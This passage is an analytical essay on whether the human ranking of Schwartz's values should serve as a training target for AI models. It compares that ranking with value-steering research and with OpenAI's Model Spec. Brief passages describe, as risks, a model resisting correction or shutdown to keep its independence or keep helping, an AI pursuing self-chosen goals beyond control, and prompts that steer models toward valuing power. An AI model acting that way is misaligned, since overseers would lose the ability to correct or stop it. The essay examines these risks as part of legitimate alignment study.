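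Users need a model to be steady, so that one that is honest today is also honest tomorrow. Steadiness is separate from coherence. A model that ranked benevolence and power joint first in every test would be steady but would not fit the circle.

### The case for the shared ranking

The shared ranking is a more serious candidate because it puts some values above others. The best argument for it is that no single company or government chose it, since most societies roughly share it. This matters because people all over the world use the same few models, so whoever picks a model's values picks them for all its users.

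The agreement also has a reason behind it if Schwartz and Bardi are right that the ranking reflects what groups need from their members. People who have internalised values don't need constant control by their group, and developers want the same from an AI agent that works for hours while nobody checks each step.

Power's place at the bottom of the ranking depends less on the method than the places above it do, so the ranking is also most robust where a mistake could do the most damage. A model that cared little about controlling people and resources would have one less reason to deceive its users or resist correction. On this argument, the ranking only has to be a better starting point than a list that a few engineers wrote.

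### From an average to an obligation

The weak point is the step from what most people value to what anyone ought to value. David Hume pointed out that what is the case does not, by itself, imply what ought to be. Most societies rank benevolence at least slightly above universalism, which puts the people one is close to ahead of everyone else. Schwartz and Bardi explain this partly by noting that concern for outsiders might threaten a group's solidarity during conflict with another group. That may well explain the ranking, but it is a poor reason to build the ranking into an AI that people on both sides of a conflict may use.

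To supply the missing premise, a defender could argue that an AI should have the values most people would accept for it, since everyone has to live with the result. That premise is reasonable, but the surveys don't show which values those are, because respondents to the Schwartz Value Survey rate each value as a guiding principle in their own lives. Someone can prize independence for themselves and still want software that follows instructions. To apply the premise, researchers would have to ask people what an AI should care about. The answers might again put benevolence first and power last, but the existing ranking can't establish that.

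Agreement among so many societies might also be evidence that their shared view is true. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation weakens this argument, because groups that teach whatever keeps them working would converge on these values even if other values were morally better. The defender can answer that keeping groups working is worthwhile in itself, but then the case rests on what the values do, and the number of societies that hold them adds little.

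### What the functional explanation supports

What a value does for a group depends on the group's circumstances. Schwartz and Bardi accept this and write that the ranking depends on features of social structure that most but not all nations share. If large households do explain why the black African samples put conformity first, conformity does for those groups much of what benevolence does elsewhere.

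A developer who used the ranking as a target would treat this variation as error. If the pass mark were a correlation of 0.80, about one in six of Schwartz and Bardi's samples would fail, including the Ugandan students. The target would apply only to AI models, but a model that matched its Ugandan users would still lose marks, even though the functional explanation gives no reason to think that those users have the wrong priorities. A target that accepted any profile within the range of human societies would be fairer, but it would give developers less guidance.

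The explanation would produce a different order for an AI anyway. It begins with families, but a model has no family and works mostly for strangers. Schwartz and Bardi say that concern for people outside one's close group becomes critical in schools and workplaces, which are much more like the settings where an assistant is useful. That is an argument for putting universalism above benevolence.

The need to gratify oneself, which explains where hedonism and stimulation rank among human values, may not apply to AI models at all, since nobody has shown that lacking enjoyment makes a model work less well.

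The functional argument better supports the two ends of the ranking, with concern for others at the top and power at the bottom. An assistant still has to cooperate with people and do useful work, and dominating or exploiting its users would damage both. The argument is little help in ordering the values in between.

### Values that change their meaning

Some of the values in between have little meaning for a model. Schwartz and Bardi, for example, trace hedonism to a person's needs as a biological organism. Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised models' hedonism scores by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than it raised any other value. This increase means that the models answered some survey questions differently. Nobody knows whether they can feel pleasure, so it may not reflect a stronger wish for enjoyment, as it would in a person.

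A developer who wanted an AI to rank hedonism seventh, as humans do, would have to decide what to train it to do. Encouraging users to enjoy themselves is closer to benevolence, since the pleasure is theirs. The simplest solution is to leave hedonism out. The other nine values would keep their order, so the developer would still have a target, though a narrower one.

Self-direction is a bigger problem because it ranks near the top. Independence may be useful in a member of a human group, but an AI that chose its own goals and acted on them would be hard to control. The human preference for self-direction may even be a reason not to make a model independent, since people who want to run their own lives have reason to want tools that leave decisions to them.

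The table compares two invented orders with the human one, with the tie for second place broken in favour of self-direction.

| Place | Human order | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence | Conformity | Benevolence |
| 2 | Self-direction | Benevolence | Self-direction |
| 3 | Universalism | Universalism | Power |
| 4 | Security | Security | Universalism |
| 5 | Conformity | Achievement | Security |
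| 6 | Achievement | Hedonism | Conformity |
| 7 | Hedonism | Stimulation | Achievement |
| 8 | Stimulation | Tradition | Hedonism |
| 9 | Tradition | Self-direction | Stimulation |
| 10 | Power | Power | Tradition |
| Rank correlation | | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Model A gives high priority to deferring to people and caring about them, and low priority to independence and power. Model B ranks power third. Model B's ranking still correlates better with the human ranking, so a developer who trained for a high correlation would prefer it. Model A is an extreme case, and a model that only swapped self-direction and conformity in the human ranking would score 0.89. But the correlation can fall more for a change that many developers would want than for one they would fear.

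One reply is that self-direction is too broad. The refined theory separates independent thought from independent action, and a developer might want a research assistant to question assumptions freely but change nothing without permission. Some independent action is also useful, because a model that always conformed would help a criminal as readily as anyone else. Both points are sound, but they come from considering what an assistant is for, not from the human ranking, which places the two kinds of self-direction third and fourth of the 19 values.

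### Where researchers' targets come from

Researchers who work with Schwartz's values differ in whether they set a target. Value FULCRA, by Yao and colleagues (2024), is the scoring tool that came closest to the human annotators in the STONIC study. According to Chetvergov and colleagues, it predicts a ten-value profile from a model's complete answer and was trained on labels that people and a GPT model produced together. Three annotators trained in psychology settled the uncertain cases. The profile places each answer at a point in a space of ten values, so a developer could reward answers that fall in a chosen region, and training would move the model there. The method would work equally well for any region, so the developer would need a separate reason for choosing one.

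Zhang and colleagues steered models to chosen profiles. They ranked the methods from least to most resource-intensive: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning on examples or preferences, and further pre-training. For each of the ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, they predicted the least intensive method that would move the score far enough. On a second dataset, 14 of the 20 predictions were right, and most of the wrong ones named a more intensive method than necessary. A prompt alone was enough in 17 cases, all except tradition in both models and security in Llama.

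Zhang and colleagues defined "far enough" as the typical difference between two national populations on a single value. Human data therefore set the size of a meaningful shift, but not its direction. The four profiles they demonstrated raised power to 0.85, raised tradition to 0.85, lowered stimulation to 0.15 and lowered universalism to 0.15. More power and less universalism would be strange aims for an assistant, and these targets make sense only as tests of the method. A developer could use the same method for better or worse aims, and if a prompt is enough, so could anyone who can write one.

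The demonstrations also show how a target for one value can conflict with human value structure. Zhang and colleagues report that a prompt raised Qwen2.5's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, and they count it as a success that the other nine values changed little. In people, a shift towards power tends to come with changes in other values. On the ideal cosine profile, a rise of 0.41 in power would go with rises of 0.33 each in achievement and security, falls of 0.33 each in benevolence and self-direction, and a fall of 0.41 in universalism. Steering one value alone is convenient for a developer, but it moves a model away from the human pattern of compatibility and conflict among values.

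Zhang and colleagues sometimes write as if the human average were the standard, as when they say their method identifies value deviations that developers can then correct. Elsewhere they present the same differences from people as a sign that models are disciplined tools, built to serve human purposes. If models are meant to serve those purposes, some of the differences may be deliberate, and removing them would make the models less useful.

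Two other teams decline to treat their references as moral standards. Zheng and colleagues say that their measure does not define a correct morality, although its name, "value-structure alignment", suggests a target. They also say that nobody should use it alone to decide whether to deploy a model, and they leave open whether a model that departs from their reference behaves any worse.

Chetvergov and colleagues likewise avoid setting a moral target, and STONIC gives no credit for favouring one value over another. Their exploratory ranking orders 17 model configurations by their consistency across ratings, choices and free answers, with Qwen3.6 27B first. They warn that others could misuse value profiles to label a system, its developer or its users as morally desirable or undesirable. This caution is sensible, but it leaves a developer who has to train the model one way or another without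 a target.

### One target or many

Perhaps there should be no single target. Zheng and colleagues draw on work by Sorensen and colleagues (2024) and other researchers in pluralistic alignment, who hold that no one set of values should represent all users or groups. They also cite research on aligning models with the values of different cultures.

The human data give this view a good deal of support, since the value at the top of a country's ranking may be the first choice of only a minority. A model trained to match the average ratings of Ruth and Dan, who rate benevolence and power in opposite ways, would rate all four of their values the same and suit neither of them.

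A model that adapted to each user instead would need a limit. Dan puts power first, so a model that adopted his priorities might help him dominate his colleagues. The limit can't come from Dan's profile, and taking it from the shared ranking would bring back the problem with using an average. Adapting to a country's average wouldn't solve this either, because people within a country also disagree and might harm one another.

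Understanding a user's values is also different from sharing them. A financial adviser can recommend safe investments to a cautious client without being cautious. Schwartz's coordinates are useful for understanding users. If a user mentions caring about tradition, a model can use the circle to infer that the user may also care about conformity and security, and then check with the user. The model needs information about how human values are structured, regardless of how its own ratings are structured.

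### Targets written for an assistant

Companies have written targets that start from the assistant's job. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values. The explanations below follow Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The matches with Schwartz's values are rough.

| Value in the Model Spec | What it involves | Nearest of Schwartz's values |
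|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it | Conformity, in part |
| Harm minimisation | Respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences | Universalism and security |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Benevolence |
| Human agency | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act | Self-direction, but the user's |
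| Care | Attending to people's circumstances, following relevant norms and doing reliable work | Benevolence and conformity |

The fourth row shows how much the role changes because Schwartz's questionnaires measure self-direction as the respondent's own independence, while the Spec is about the independence of the people the model serves. A model could meet this part of the Spec very well and still rate self-direction low for itself.

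OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because its models are becoming more capable. As they take more consequential actions, they will face situations that their instructions do not cover. In those situations, they need to understand human values and use judgement while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This comes closer to giving a model values than a list of rules would.

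The clearest order in the Spec is an order of authority, although OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that instructions at the highest level can come only from the Spec, that users can explicitly override some of its principles, and that its guidelines are even weaker defaults. Schwartz's ranking has no counterpart, because it orders goals and doesn't cover who may give instructions.

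OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026, before the revision. The company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and it does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command, even where some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

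This worry also made the shared ranking attractive. The ranking would replace the company's choice with an average of many people's values, while the Spec leaves much of the choice to each user. For an assistant, the Spec's answer is better in most cases, because a user who wants help with a letter has no reason to accept an average person's priorities. But OpenAI still decides where the firm boundaries are and what counts as harm, and its own interests play a part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims, alongside preventing serious harm to others.

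The Spec also addresses the danger that a model with knowledge of people's values will privately decide what someone "really" wants, taking the decision away from that person. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a choice the user has made. A model using Schwartz's circle can therefore suggest that a user who values tradition might prefer the conventional option, but the user has to confirm it.

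The Spec's instructions on oversight go well beyond ranking power low. According to Mowshowitz, it tells models to support correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to follow and report signs that something has gone wrong with them. A model could rank benevolence first and power last and still resist being switched off, because it valued its independence or wanted to go on helping people.

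The Spec has weaknesses as a target. Mowshowitz points out that its five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed style guidance about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. Kindness and love of humanity are close to benevolence and universalism, the values the human evidence best supports.

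Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the Spec's rules of action. He thinks the revision has, if anything, widened the difference. A description of character is closer in form to a value profile, since both concern what an agent cares about across many situations. Choosing one character over another still requires reasons, and it is not enough that a trait is common among people.

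A model may also fall short of a published target. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. To measure the shortfall, testers need situations in which instructions conflict, users want something they may regret, or someone tries to shut the model down, and Schwartz's questionnaires contain none of these.
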